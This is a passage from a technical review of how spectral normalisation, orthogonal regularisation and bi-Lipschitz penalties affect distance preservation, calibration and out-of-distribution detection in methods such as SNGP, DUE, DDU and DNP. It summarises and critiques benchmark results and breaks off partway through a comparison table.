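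Power iteration is exact for dense layers and 1×1 convolutions. For larger kernels, the approximation in DUE can only underestimate the spectral norm, so the true norm may exceed c. Liu and colleagues suspect that this imprecise control is one reason convolutional networks need a larger c. They leave open whether normalisation controls these layers well enough to explain their results.

Batch normalisation can also undo the limit. It subtracts each channel's mean, divides by the channel's standard deviation, then applies a learned scale γ and a shift. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest value of |γ|/(standard deviation) over the channels. If γ is 1 and a channel has a standard deviation of 0.1, the layer stretches differences in that channel tenfold. In 15 Wide ResNets trained without spectral normalisation, van Amersfoort and colleagues found values up to about 12, with 95% of the channels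 above one. A convolution with a norm of 0.9 followed by batch normalisation with a constant of 12 can stretch distances by a factor of 10.8.

SNGP normalises only the convolutions. DUE also constrains batch normalisation, dividing γ by the ratio of the layer's Lipschitz constant to the chosen bound. This gives the whole network a finite upper Lipschitz bound but doesn't guarantee a lower one, which would require c < 1, because DUE still uses c = 3.

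### Which distances survive downsampling

The proof fails for every value of c if the network downsamples. A layer that halves the height and width of its input cannot use the plain shortcut x + g(x), because its input and output differ in size. Also, no map to fewer dimensions is bi-Lipschitz. BiLipNet, covered later, avoids the problem with a different architecture. Smith and colleagues instead study which distances an ordinary convolutional ResNet can still preserve, and find that this depends on frequency.

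Any image is a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as the outline of a large object, and high frequencies carry fine detail. A convolution with stride 2, the usual way to downsample, gives the same result as an ordinary convolution followed by discarding every second pixel in each direction. Discarding pixels loses fine detail but preserves gradual changes, such as a slow shift from dark to light. For example, a row of pixels that alternates between +1 and −1 becomes a row of +1s, which no later layer can distinguish from a row that was constant from the start. In a network with two such layers, frequencies below a quarter of the original maximum pass through intact.

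The remaining question is whether the residual blocks preserve low-frequency distances up to the point where downsampling occurs. A convolution multiplies each frequency by its own factor and cannot move content from one frequency to another. Batch normalisation rescales a whole channel at once. ReLU is harder to analyse, because it multiplies the image by a mask of zeros and ones, which spreads each frequency over others. Smith and colleagues show that this spreading cannot increase the low-frequency difference between two images if the low band contains at least as much of their difference as any other band of the same width. If g is also a contraction (a function with a Lipschitz constant below one), it shrinks low-frequency distances. The argument for residual blocks then applies to those distances alone and gives them a positive lower bound.

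The theorem requires the difference between the two images to be dominated by low frequencies, both at the input and in the feature maps leading to each downsampling layer. Smith and colleagues tested this on small Wide ResNets trained on FashionMNIST. The condition held for 86% of the inputs, but for only about 18% to 54% of the feature maps after the residual blocks.

They also checked the conclusion directly by measuring how often the residual branch shrank the low-frequency distance between pairs of images. With c at 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99, it did so for 100% of pairs in all four blocks. With c = 6, the rates were 95% and 92% in the first two blocks and 100% in the others. Without normalisation, the rate was 86% in the second block and 100% in the others.

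The theory therefore describes these networks better than its conditions suggest. But the unnormalised network passed the check nearly as often as the network with c = 6, so training may account for most of the effect at the values of c common in practice. On CIFAR-10, networks with a large c often failed the check early in training and mostly passed it by the end, which Smith and colleagues could not explain. The checks also compared images within one dataset, so they do not show that the network keeps unfamiliar images away from familiar ones, which OOD detection requires.

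A deliberate search did find collapsed pairs, even when the two images differed mainly in their low frequencies. Adding a filter that removes high frequencies after every block prevented the collapse but greatly reduced accuracy.

### SNGP: a Gaussian process on random features

The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) of Liu and colleagues replaces the usual output layer with a Gaussian process, whose variance grows with distance from the training features. An exact Gaussian process compares each input with all the training examples, which is too slow for large datasets. SNGP therefore turns the feature vector h into about a thousand random features,

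Φ(h) = √(2/D)·cos(−W_L·h + b_L),

where D is their number and W_L and b_L contain random values that stay fixed. The inner product of two such vectors approximates the kernel. Each logit is a weighted sum of the random features, and the network learns the weights by ordinary gradient descent.

To compute the variance, SNGP builds a matrix for each class that starts as the identity. Each training example adds p(1 − p)·ΦΦᵀ, where p is the probability the model gives to that class. The variance for a new input is ΦᵀΣΦ, where Σ is the inverse of this matrix. The variance is small in directions that the training examples cover and stays large in the others. To make a prediction, SNGP draws ten sets of logits from the resulting Gaussian distribution and averages their softmax probabilities. The draws add little computation because the feature extractor runs only once.

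For OOD detection, Liu and colleagues used the score K/(K + Σ exp(logit)), where K is the number of classes. Unlike the softmax, this score depends on the overall level of the logits. With ten classes, it is 0.50 when all logits are 0 and 0.95 when all are −3, although every softmax probability is 0.1 in both cases.

On two-dimensional toy data, a network with the Gaussian process but no normalisation was still confident on inputs far from both the data and the boundary between classes. With normalisation, its uncertainty closely resembled that of an exact Gaussian process. The image experiments used a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and included versions with only one of the two components. The table gives averages over ten runs.

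| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, damaged images | AUPR, SVHN | AUPR, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 96.0% | 0.023 | 0.153 | 0.781 | 0.835 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 96.0% | 0.025 | 0.178 | 0.974 | 0.859 |
| Gaussian process only | 95.9% | 0.029 | 0.175 | 0.976 | 0.887 |
| SNGP | 95.9% | 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.990 | 0.905 |
| Ensemble of ten | 96.6% | 0.010 | 0.087 | 0.964 | 0.888 |

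Neither component alone improved calibration, and each made it worse on damaged images. Together they reduced ECE on damaged images from 0.153 to 0.090, almost as low as the ensemble's. SNGP took 6 milliseconds per image, compared with 4 for the plain network and 38 for the ensemble.

The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100. Spectral normalisation alone raised ECE from 0.085 to 0.098, the Gaussian process alone lowered it to 0.064, and SNGP, which combines the two, reached 0.025, close to the ensemble's 0.021. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the AUPR was 0.745 for the plain network, 0.745 and 0.746 for the networks with only one of the two components, and 0.801 for SNGP.

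The argument for distance awareness predicts this result, which is the paper's best evidence that normalisation helps. But these models used c = 6, so the lower bound in the proof cannot explain it.

SNGP's advantage on SVHN is probably smaller than the table suggests. The plain network's AUPR was 0.781, while every other model in the study scored at least 0.96. Two later papers compared SNGP with a plain network by AUROC on the same pair of datasets, and neither found a difference larger than the variation between runs. Van Amersfoort and colleagues reported 0.940 for SNGP and 0.932 for a plain Wide ResNet. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, reported 0.940 for SNGP and 0.944 for the plain network.

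Liu and colleagues also tested BERT on chatbot requests, some within the chatbot's 150 topics and some outside them. SNGP raised the AUROC for detecting out-of-scope requests from 0.897 to 0.969 and lowered ECE from 0.024 to 0.014. The Gaussian process alone reached an AUROC of 0.941 but tripled ECE to 0.075. Normalising one dense layer corrected that increase, which is hard to attribute to distance preservation throughout the network.

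### DUE: a Gaussian process with inducing points

Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE) also ends in a Gaussian process but approximates it differently. Van Amersfoort and colleagues object that using a fixed number of random features makes SNGP's output layer a linear model. With enough data, such a model becomes certain everywhere, even where there is no training data. They showed this on a one-dimensional regression problem with a gap in the training data. With 1,000 training points, SNGP was very uncertain in the gap. With a million, it was as certain there as on the data, while DUE remained uncertain.

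DUE summarises the training set with inducing points, which are artificial examples placed in feature space. Training moves them to where they best reproduce the full Gaussian process. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10. A pass through the training data took 107 seconds, compared with 103 seconds for an ordinary network.

Deep kernel learning, which combines a neural network with a Gaussian process in this way, had previously given poor uncertainty estimates. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trace this to the complexity penalty in the training objective. The penalty contains the logarithm of the determinant of the kernel matrix, which falls as the features of different inputs become more alike. With two inputs and no noise, the determinant is 1 − k², where k is the kernel value between them, so it is 1 for features that are far apart (k = 0) and about 0.02 for features that nearly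 coincide (k = 0.99). The objective therefore rewards feature collapse, and the feature extractor needs a constraint to counteract it.

With c = 3, DUE had an accuracy of 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and an AUROC of 0.958 for detecting SVHN. The plain network had 96.2% and 0.932, and an ensemble of five had 96.6% and 0.967. DUE was 0.6 percentage points less accurate than the plain network but had most of the ensemble's advantage in detection.

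To test the constraint, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained the same output layer on a different feature extractor, VGG-19, which has neither residual connections nor spectral normalisation. The AUROC fell to 0.876. With another deep kernel method it fell from 0.959 to 0.498, no better than chance. But VGG-19 is also an older and less accurate architecture (about 94% here). Because the comparison changes the architecture, the residual connections and the normalisation together, we can't tell how much of the drop came from removing the normalisation.

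DUE also works for regression. In one test, on a dataset of about 750 infants, it predicted how much each individual would benefit from a treatment and referred the least certain cases to an expert. When DUE referred the 10% of cases with the highest uncertainty, its error on the rest was 0.48, against 0.91 when it referred 10% at random. For an ensemble of five networks designed for this task, the figures were 0.76 and 1.14. DUE's uncertainty clearly identified difficult cases, but the test did not include a version of DUE without spectral normalisation.

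### DDU: a density fitted after training

Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) keeps the ordinary softmax layer and trains with cross-entropy. After training, Mukhoti and colleagues compute the mean and covariance of the features for each class and use them to define the density

p(z) = Σ_c π_c·N(z; μ_c, Σ_c),

where z is a feature vector, π_c is the share of training examples in class c, and N is the Gaussian density with that class's mean and covariance. A low density marks an input as unfamiliar. Suppose there is one feature, and two classes have means of 0 and 10 and standard deviations of 1. An input with a feature of 20 lies ten standard deviations from the nearer mean and has a tiny density, even though a softmax layer would be almost certain that it belongs to the second class.

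DDU uses the spread of the softmax probabilities to detect ambiguous inputs, such as a badly written digit that may be a 1 or a 7. It uses the density to detect unfamiliar inputs, such as a photograph of a shirt given to a digit classifier. More training data of the same kind would help with the shirt but not with the digit. DUQ confuses the two cases because an ambiguous digit lies between two centroids and so looks far from both. Because DDU's softmax layer is an ordinary one, temperature scaling works as usual.

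Mukhoti and colleagues compared the methods on a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, over 25 runs. The last three columns show AUROC for three OOD datasets, including Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 96.0% | 0.0085 | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 0.0155 | 0.937 | 0.859 | 0.868 |
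| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.0180 | 0.940 | 0.911 | 0.900 |
| DDU | 96.0% | 0.0085 | 0.979 | 0.913 | 0.911 |
| Ensemble of five | 96.6% | 0.0076 | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |

DDU detected OOD images about as well as the ensemble and better than SNGP, with a simpler output layer. Its accuracy and ECE were the same as the plain network's, so normalisation did not change calibration here. SNGP's ECE was 0.018, as in its own paper, but the plain network's ECE was 0.0085 here and 0.023 in that paper. Whether SNGP improves calibration on clean CIFAR-10 images therefore depends on how well calibrated the baseline is.

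On CIFAR-100, DDU had slightly higher accuracy than the plain network (81.0% against 80.3%) and slightly lower ECE (0.041 against 0.046). The ensemble did better than DDU on both, with an accuracy of 82.8% and an ECE of 0.033.

The plain network's uncertainty comes from its softmax and DDU's comes from the density, so these comparisons do not show whether the density would have helped an unnormalised network just as much. Mukhoti and colleagues argue that it would not, citing an experiment on handwritten digits. The densities of digits and clothing images did not overlap in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation, but they did in LeNet and VGG-16, which have no residual connections. As with DUE, this comparison changes the architecture as well as the normalisation. Later studies, discussed below, vary c or remove only the normalisation.

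### SNGP in 2026

A recent independent benchmark by Hofman and colleagues tests SNGP and DDU. It measures OOD detection and selective prediction, in which a model rejects the inputs with the most uncertain predictions. The selective score is the model's accuracy on the remaining inputs, averaged over all rejection rates. The other columns are AUROC values.

| Model | ImageNet, selective | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD | CIFAR-10, selective | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD |
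|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.991 | 0.847 | 0.884 |
| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.995 | 0.899 | 0.935 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |

SNGP did worse than the plain network on every measure. It also did badly at active learning, where a model chooses which images people label next. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy averaged 0.739 over the labelling rounds, compared with 0.794 for a plain network given randomly chosen images.

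Part of this may be due to the settings. Hofman and colleagues used c = 6 for a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. Liu and colleagues had chosen that value for a Wide ResNet in the original SNGP paper, and they recommend a new search for each model. On ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues also fine-tuned pre-trained weights for 20 epochs, so the network had learned most of its features without the constraint.

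The choice of uncertainty score matters too. The benchmark measured how much predictions differed across 100 draws from the Gaussian process, instead of using the score from the SNGP paper. When Hofman and colleagues replaced their entropy-based measure of these differences with one based on squared differences, SNGP's AUROC on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, fell from 0.781 to 0.567. A carefully tuned SNGP might therefore do better than these results suggest, but with its published settings it currently looks like a poor choice.

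DDU performed better, and Hofman and colleagues recommend it where an ensemble would take too much compute. But it scored 0.681 on near-OOD detection with ImageNet, against 0.777 for the plain network. This is a serious weakness when unfamiliar inputs are expected to resemble the training data.

A medical study from February 2026 is much more favourable to SNGP. In *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification in Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-Normalized Neural Gaussian Processes*, Meleti and Nirschl (2026) trained ResNet-18 classifiers on microscope images of white blood cells and tested whether low confidence identified images from other datasets. For images of heart tissue, the AUROC was 0.386 for the plain network and 1.000 for SNGP. For images of amyloid plaques, which are protein deposits in the brain, it was 0.613 for the plain network and 0.992 for SNGP. The plain network had an accuracy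 of 98.4% and an ECE of 0.004, compared with 98.1% and 0.003 for SNGP.

They then trained the same models on the plaque images. SNGP improved the AUROC on five of the six other datasets, for example from 0.497 to 0.856 on blood cells from another laboratory. All the models scored below 0.5 on the sixth. That dataset also shows amyloid plaques and has the same class labels, so confident predictions may be appropriate there and the low scores are not necessarily a failure.

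An AUROC of 0.386 means the plain network was usually more confident about heart tissue than about the blood cells it had learned to classify. SNGP corrected a severe failure on images a person could easily tell apart, whereas the plain networks in the benchmark had no such failure. Meleti and Nirschl compared SNGP only with the plain network and with dropout, which averages ten passes through a network with randomly disabled units. They did not test an ensemble. They also did not test SNGP's two components separately, so the improvement could come from the Gaussian process, the normalisation or the two together.

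## Orthogonal regularisation: holding every singular value near one

Orthogonal regularisation pushes all the singular values of a weight matrix towards one, whereas spectral normalisation limits only the largest. Raising the small values can in principle stop a layer from shrinking distances, even in a network without residual connections.

### The penalty

Brock, Lim and colleagues (2016), in *Neural Photo Editing with Introspective Adversarial Networks*, proposed orthogonal regularisation while building an image-editing tool. Their penalty is

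Σ |WWᵀ − I|,

where I is the identity matrix and the sum is over all layers and entries. The entries of WWᵀ are the inner products of the rows of W, so the penalty is zero when the rows are perpendicular and have length one. Earlier work had found that training goes better when it starts from orthogonal matrices, and Brock and colleagues wanted to keep the weights close to orthogonal throughout. The penalty improved test accuracy on CIFAR-100. They suspect that it stops the weights from becoming so small that part of the network goes unused.

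A common later form squares the entries. For a square matrix with singular values σᵢ, it equals

λ·‖WᵀW − I‖² = λ·Σᵢ (σᵢ² − 1)².

The squared penalty sums (σ² − 1)² over the singular values σ of W. If these are 3 and 0.5, the sum is about 64 + 0.56, and the gradient that reduces the 3 is 64 times as large as the one that increases the 0.5. A singular value of zero adds only 1 to the sum, and the gradient there is zero, so the penalty alone can't increase it. The squared penalty is therefore much better at preventing stretching than at preventing the shrinking that causes feature collapse.

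Minimising the penalty alone quickly brings the singular values close to one. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with the right step size, each step turns a singular value σ into σ(3 − σ²)/2. A value of 0.5 then goes to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. A value of 3 would jump to −9, so one first rescales the matrix to a spectral norm of at most one. In real training, the classification loss also changes the weights at every step, so the singular values end up near one but have no strict upper or lower bound.

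### Square and non-square layers

If W is square and WᵀW = I, then

‖Wx − Wy‖² = (x − y)ᵀWᵀW(x − y) = ‖x − y‖².

The layer preserves every distance, and so does any stack of such layers without activations between them. A layer with more outputs than inputs can also preserve distances. For example, the column (0.6, 0.8) turns a number t into the vector (0.6t, 0.8t), which has length |t|. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs cannot, because it sends some directions to zero even when its rows are perpendicular unit vectors.

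Bansal, Chen and Wang (2018), in *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?*, consider the squared penalty flawed for matrices with more columns than rows, because WᵀW can't then equal the identity. They propose a double penalty, ‖WᵀW − I‖² + ‖WWᵀ − I‖², to cover both shapes. But for a matrix with m rows and n columns, the two terms differ only by the constant n − m, so they have the same gradient, and the double penalty has the same effect as doubling the weight of the ordinary one. Neither penalty can recover the directions that W loses because of its shape, which add a fixed amount to the loss whatever the weights are.

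Bansal and colleagues also propose a penalty called SRIP, the spectral norm of WᵀW − I. When W has at least as many rows as columns, it penalises only the singular value whose square is furthest from one. Two rounds of power iteration give a good enough estimate of the norm.

### Reshaped kernels and orthogonal convolutions

To apply these penalties to a convolution, Bansal and colleagues reshape its kernel into a matrix with one column per filter. A 3×3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels becomes a 576×64 matrix. *Deep Isometric Learning for Visual Recognition* (2020) points out that making this matrix orthogonal is not the same as making the convolution orthogonal.

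The difference arises because a convolution applies its filters to overlapping patches. A one-dimensional filter with two entries of 0.71 has norm one, so its penalty is zero. As it slides along a row of pixels one at a time, it turns a row of 1s into a row of 1.41s, and a row that alternates between +1 and −1 into zeros. The convolution's singular values therefore range from 0 to 1.41. If the filter moves two pixels at a time, the patches don't overlap and every singular value is one. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) proves that an orthogonal reshaped kernel gives an orthogonal convolution when the stride equals the kernel size. Most convolutions in image classifiers have a 3×3 kernel and a stride of 1 or 2, so a network can have a penalty of zero and still lose fine detail.

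### Fixed scale and stable gradients

A square orthogonal layer can only rotate or reflect its input. Suppose one input coordinate indicates the class and another contains noise of the same size. An ordinary layer with 3 and 0.1 on its diagonal makes the useful coordinate 30 times as large as the noise, whereas an orthogonal layer keeps the two the same size. The network can still discard the noise through an activation or a layer with fewer outputs, but any change of scale has to come from another part of the network, such as an unconstrained output layer or batch normalisation.

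Adding batch normalisation after an orthogonal weight matrix may leave the combined layer far from orthogonal. Jia (2016), in *Improving training of deep neural networks via Singular Value Bounding*, proves that the combined layer's singular values lie between the smallest and largest values of |γ|/(standard deviation) over the channels, which can differ widely. Jia's remedy, bounded batch normalisation, leaves each layer one free overall scale but limits how far any channel can deviate from the average.

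Orthogonal layers are less flexible, but they keep gradients stable. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient of the loss by the transpose of each layer's weight matrix W, which has the same singular values as W. Over 50 layers, the gradient shrinks to 0.5% of its size if every singular value is 0.9, and grows 117 times if every one is 1.1. With orthogonal matrices, only the activations change the gradient's size. However, *Deep Isometric Learning* found that an orthogonal penalty alone was not enough to train very deep plain networks.

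### Allowing a margin around one

Stability matters most in recurrent networks, which apply the same matrix at every step of a sequence. Vorontsov, Trabelsi and colleagues (2017), in *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies*, used these networks to test how strict the orthogonality constraint should be. They wrote the matrix as USVᵀ, kept U and V exactly orthogonal, and confined the singular values in S to the range from 1 − m to 1 + m. Their tasks included recognising handwritten MNIST digits from one pixel at a time and predicting the next character of a sentence, measured in bits per character (lower is better).

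| Margin m | Accuracy, digits | Bits, sentences up to 75 characters | Bits, sentences up to 300 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2% | 2.16 | 2.20 |
| 0.01 | 85.5% | 2.16 | 2.20 |
| 0.1 | 94.1% | 2.12 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 93.8% | 2.06 | 2.36 |
| No limit | 93.2% | 2.06 | 2.34 |

Exact orthogonality lowered the score on the digits by 17 percentage points but gave the best results on the longer sentences. The starting weights also mattered a lot. All the networks in the table started from orthogonal matrices, while an unconstrained network that started from ordinary random weights reached only 66.7% on the digits.

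The fixed scale seems to cause most of the harm on the digits. These networks used tanh, an activation that shrinks its input slightly at every step. When Vorontsov and colleagues multiplied the input to tanh by 1.05, the exactly orthogonal network nearly matched the best result. On a harder version of the task with shuffled pixels, they replaced tanh with an activation that preserves length, and all the margins worked equally well. On this task, slight overall amplification mattered more than scaling directions differently.

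Jia applied a similar idea to image classifiers. The method, singular value bounding, trains the network normally for a full pass through the data, then computes the singular values of each weight matrix and moves any outside the range from 1/(1 + ε) to 1 + ε to the nearest end of that range. On CIFAR-10, this lowered the error of a plain 20-layer network from 9.2% to 8.0%, and that of a 38-layer network from 12.1% to 9.9%. For a 68-layer residual network, the average error over five runs fell from 6.2% to 5.8%, and to 5.5% with bounded batch normalisation. On ImageNet, the improvement was smaller than Jia had expected.

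The residual network used ε = 0.5, which allows singular values from 0.67 to 1.5. Over 20 layers, this range guarantees only that the weight matrices together stretch distances by a factor of at most about 3,300 and, if none of them reduces the dimension, shrink them by at most the same factor. A range wide enough to help accuracy can therefore be too wide to give a useful bound on how much distances change.

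### Gains in image classification

Bansal and colleagues tested their penalties on larger image classifiers. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-100.

| Network | No penalty | Squared penalty | Double penalty | SRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 25.4% | 25.0% | 25.8% | 25.1% |
| Wide ResNet | 20.5% | 18.6% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| ResNeXt | 18.5% | 17.6% | 19.8% | 17.0% |

SRIP lowered the error of all three networks by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the improvement was 0.2 to 0.6 points. On ImageNet, SRIP reduced the share of images whose correct class was not among the top five guesses from 9.8% to 8.3% for a ResNet-34, but only from 7.0% to 6.9% for a ResNet-50.

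ResNeXt had a higher error with the double penalty than with no penalty. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the kind of orthogonality that the added term enforces, but that term has the same gradient as the original one, so the doubled weight or chance is a more likely cause. The benefit of the penalty is therefore less dependable than it appears from SRIP's results alone.

Bansal and colleagues obtained these gains with a penalty whose weight they reduced in stages from epoch 20 and set to zero after epoch 120 of 200. They had found that the penalty helped early in training but could do slight harm near the end, when they think it becomes "overly strict". When they kept the penalty's weight constant for the Wide ResNet, SRIP's error rose by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.9 points on CIFAR-100, though it was still below that of the network with no penalty. The results are therefore good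 evidence that near-orthogonal weights help optimisation, but much weaker evidence about a finished network that has to preserve distances.

### Exactly orthogonal networks in 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly replaces the penalty with layers that are orthogonal by construction. One way is to train an unconstrained matrix θ and use W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every θ. In two dimensions, W is a rotation, and training adjusts its angle. Brau and colleagues describe several such constructions, and optimisers that keep the weight matrix orthogonal at every update.

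Convolutions are harder to constrain because the whole operation has to be orthogonal while the kernel stays small. The 2025 scheme, AOC, builds a kernel by combining small orthogonal pieces and adds a reshaped kernel to handle the stride. Training a ResNet-34 with large batches took 13% longer with AOC than with ordinary convolutions, whereas an earlier method doubled the time.

AOC networks reached 91.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.3 million parameters and 68.2% on ImageNet with 53 million, both without batch normalisation. The ordinary ResNet50 in Bui and Liu's experiments reached 76.2% on ImageNet with about half as many parameters. The architectures and training differ, so this gap is only a rough estimate of the accuracy lost to exact orthogonality. The choice of loss made a larger difference, as an AOC network of the same size reached only 42.1% on ImageNet with loss settings chosen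 for guaranteed robustness to small input changes.

Other constructions can be more accurate than orthogonal layers. *LDLT ℒ-Lipschitz Network* (2025) compared six ways of building networks with a fixed Lipschitz bound. Orthogonal layers had an average accuracy rank of 3.4, compared with 2.0 for the best method, which does not require orthogonal weights.

Scale is no longer much of an obstacle. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends exactly orthogonal weights to models with billions of parameters. Each layer rotates the channels, shifts the image and rotates the channels back, which avoids the need for orthogonal kernels. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library, collects many of the published layers and is meant to make experiments on ImageNet practical. Researchers are still working on the optimisation, as in *Splitting and Alternating Minimization Methods for Training Orthogonal Deep Feedforward Networks*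 (2026), which treats orthogonality as a way to reduce overfitting.

Most of this research is about the upper Lipschitz bound, which gives guarantees against small, deliberate changes to an input. Exactly orthogonal weights do not ensure a lower bound for the network. AOC's strided layers can reduce the dimension, and MaxMin, a common activation in such networks, sorts its inputs in pairs. MaxMin preserves the length of every vector but maps both (1, 2) and (2, 1) to (2, 1), so two different inputs can have the same features.

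### Evidence on calibration and OOD detection

There is far less evidence on how orthogonal regularisation affects uncertainty than on how it affects accuracy. Venkataramanan and Denzler measured ECE and OOD detection with an orthogonal penalty on the weights, using one architecture and one pair of datasets. They found modest improvements over no regularisation, but accuracy fell by about one percentage point. The next section covers their comparison.

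Two other papers report better calibration from an "orthogonality constraint", but they apply it to the features rather than the weights. Choi, Som and Turaga (2020), in *Role of Orthogonality Constraints in Improving Properties of Deep Networks*, split each image's feature vector into blocks, use these as the columns of a matrix Z, and penalise ‖ZᵀZ − I‖². They report lower calibration error on four image datasets. Wang, Som and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable COVID-19 Chest X-Ray Classification via Orthogonality Constraint*, also report lower calibration error with 1,125 chest X-rays, and three-class accuracy rose from 78.5% to 82.0%.

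These results provide little evidence about distance preservation, because the penalty makes the blocks of a single image's features perpendicular to each other but does not compare one image with another. If a network gave every image the same Z, with perpendicular columns of length one, the penalty would be zero even though the features had collapsed completely.

*OrthoGrad Improves Neural Calibration* (2025) also links orthogonality to ECE, but its method makes each gradient update orthogonal to the layer's current weights. This changes the path of training but does not limit the singular values of the weights.

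## Bi-Lipschitz weight regularisation and the direct comparison of the four methods

Bi-Lipschitz weight regularisation penalises a layer only when its singular values fall outside a range set by a lower and an upper bound. Orthogonal regularisation penalises every singular value that differs from one, even when a layer needs to scale some directions more than others. Venkataramanan and Denzler introduced the bi-Lipschitz penalty as part of the Distance-informed Neural Process (DNP), a model that uses distances between inputs to make its predictions. They also trained versions of DNP that replaced this penalty with a two-sided gradient penalty, an orthogonal penalty or a spectral norm penalty, so their paper compares the four constraints on one task.

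### Neural processes and DNP's two paths

A neural process learns from many related functions, instead of learning just one as an ordinary network does, so it can predict a new function from a few of its values. In *Neural Processes*, Garnelo, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) aimed for a model that estimates its uncertainty as a Gaussian process does but needs as little computation to run as a neural network.

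For example, each function might be the temperature over one day. The model receives a few readings (the context set) from a new day and predicts the temperature at other times (the target set). An encoder turns each reading and its time into a vector, averages these vectors, and turns the average into a Gaussian distribution over a latent variable, a vector that summarises the whole day. A decoder takes a sample from this distribution and a target time, and outputs a mean and a spread for the temperature. If the readings fit several curves, different samples should give different predictions, which makes the model's overall prediction uncertain.

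The average doesn't record which readings were close to the target time. DNP keeps this summary as its global path and adds a local path, which works separately for each target:

1. A feature extractor h turns the target input and every context input into feature vectors, u_t for the target and u_c for context point c. The new penalty acts on the weights of h.
2. The model gives each context point an attention weight that falls with distance, α_c = exp(−‖u_t − u_c‖/√d) / Σ exp(−‖u_t − u_k‖/√d), where d is the number of features and the sum is over all context points k.
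3. The model uses these weights to combine what it knows about the context points into a Gaussian distribution over a second latent variable, which belongs to this target alone.
4. The decoder takes a sample of each latent variable, together with the target's features u_t, and makes the prediction.

With d = 256, two context points at distances 16 and 32 from the target have weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If h maps both points onto the target, each has a weight of 0.5, even though one was nearer. The local path therefore needs an h that preserves distances.

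Venkataramanan and Denzler write that the weights approach zero for an input far from all the context points, so that the local distribution returns to a standard normal with no information about the target. This doesn't follow from their formula, because the weights always sum to one. With a single feature and context points at 0 and 1, a target at 3 gives weights of 0.27 and 0.73, and so does a target at 300. The attention weights can therefore be the same for a slightly unusual input and an extremely unusual one. If DNP's uncertainty grows with distance, the growth must come from the decoder, which receives u_t directly.

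Image classification involves learning only one function, from images to labels, so the context set is a random sample of labelled training images, with 16 to 128 images during training and 100 at test time. The feature extractor is VGG-16, a convolutional network without residual connections, followed by a linear layer that reduces its 512 features to 256.

### The penalty and its cost

For a network with layers l = 1 to L, the penalty is

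Σₗ [max(0, λ₁ − σₗ,min)² + max(0, σₗ,max − λ₂)²],

where σₗ,min and σₗ,max are the smallest and largest singular values of layer l, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the lower and upper bounds. The training loss adds β times this penalty to the neural process's own loss, which rewards good predictions on the target set. For images, Venkataramanan and Denzler set λ₁ = 0.1, λ₂ = 1.0 and β = 0.5.

The formula uses only the largest and smallest singular values of each layer. If several singular values are below λ₁, the penalty raises the smallest first and acts on the next one only once it becomes the smallest.

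Power iteration, which spectral normalisation relies on, finds the largest singular value but not the smallest. DNP uses LOBPCG, an iterative method that finds the largest or smallest eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix. It applies LOBPCG to WWᵀ or WᵀW, whichever is smaller, and takes the square roots of the eigenvalues to get the singular values of W. LOBPCG starts from a trial vector v and computes vᵀAv/vᵀv, where A is the symmetric matrix. This ratio lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues and reaches them only at the matching eigenvectors. Each step replaces v with the vector that most improves the ratio among all combinations of v, the direction that improves the ratio fastest, and the direction of the previous step.

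A full singular value decomposition of a p×q matrix takes on the order of p·q·min(p, q) operations. LOBPCG takes on the order of T·p·q, where T is the number of iterations, about 5 to 10. For the 512×256 layer, that is 26 to 51 times fewer operations, ignoring constant factors. Venkataramanan and Denzler give these operation counts but no measured training times. The penalty adds no computation at prediction time because the singular values are computed only during training.

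An unfinished run overestimates σ_min and underestimates σ_max, because the ratio can't go below the smallest eigenvalue or above the largest. The computed penalty is therefore too small. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torch.lobpcg*, the basic version of the algorithm can also fail on some inputs. DNP uses the more robust version.

The penalty controls only the weights, so the activations need their own positive lower Lipschitz bound. DNP uses Leaky ReLU throughout. With a common default slope of 0.01 for negative inputs, this activation can shrink the difference between two inputs to a hundredth of its size, a stronger contraction than λ₁ = 0.1 permits in a weight matrix.

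### One matrix under the weight-based methods

Take a 2×2 matrix with singular values of 1.5 and 0.05. It stretches one direction too much and nearly erases the other. With bounds of 0.1 and 1.0, the new penalty is

(0.1 − 0.05)² + (1.5 − 1.0)² = 0.0025 + 0.25 = 0.2525.

The squared orthogonal penalty is (1.5² − 1)² + (0.05² − 1)² = 1.5625 + 0.9950, or about 2.56. The table shows how each method affects the two values, ignoring the rest of the training loss.

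| Method | Penalty | Effect on 1.5 | Effect on 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation, c = 1 | none | becomes 1.0 | becomes 0.033 |
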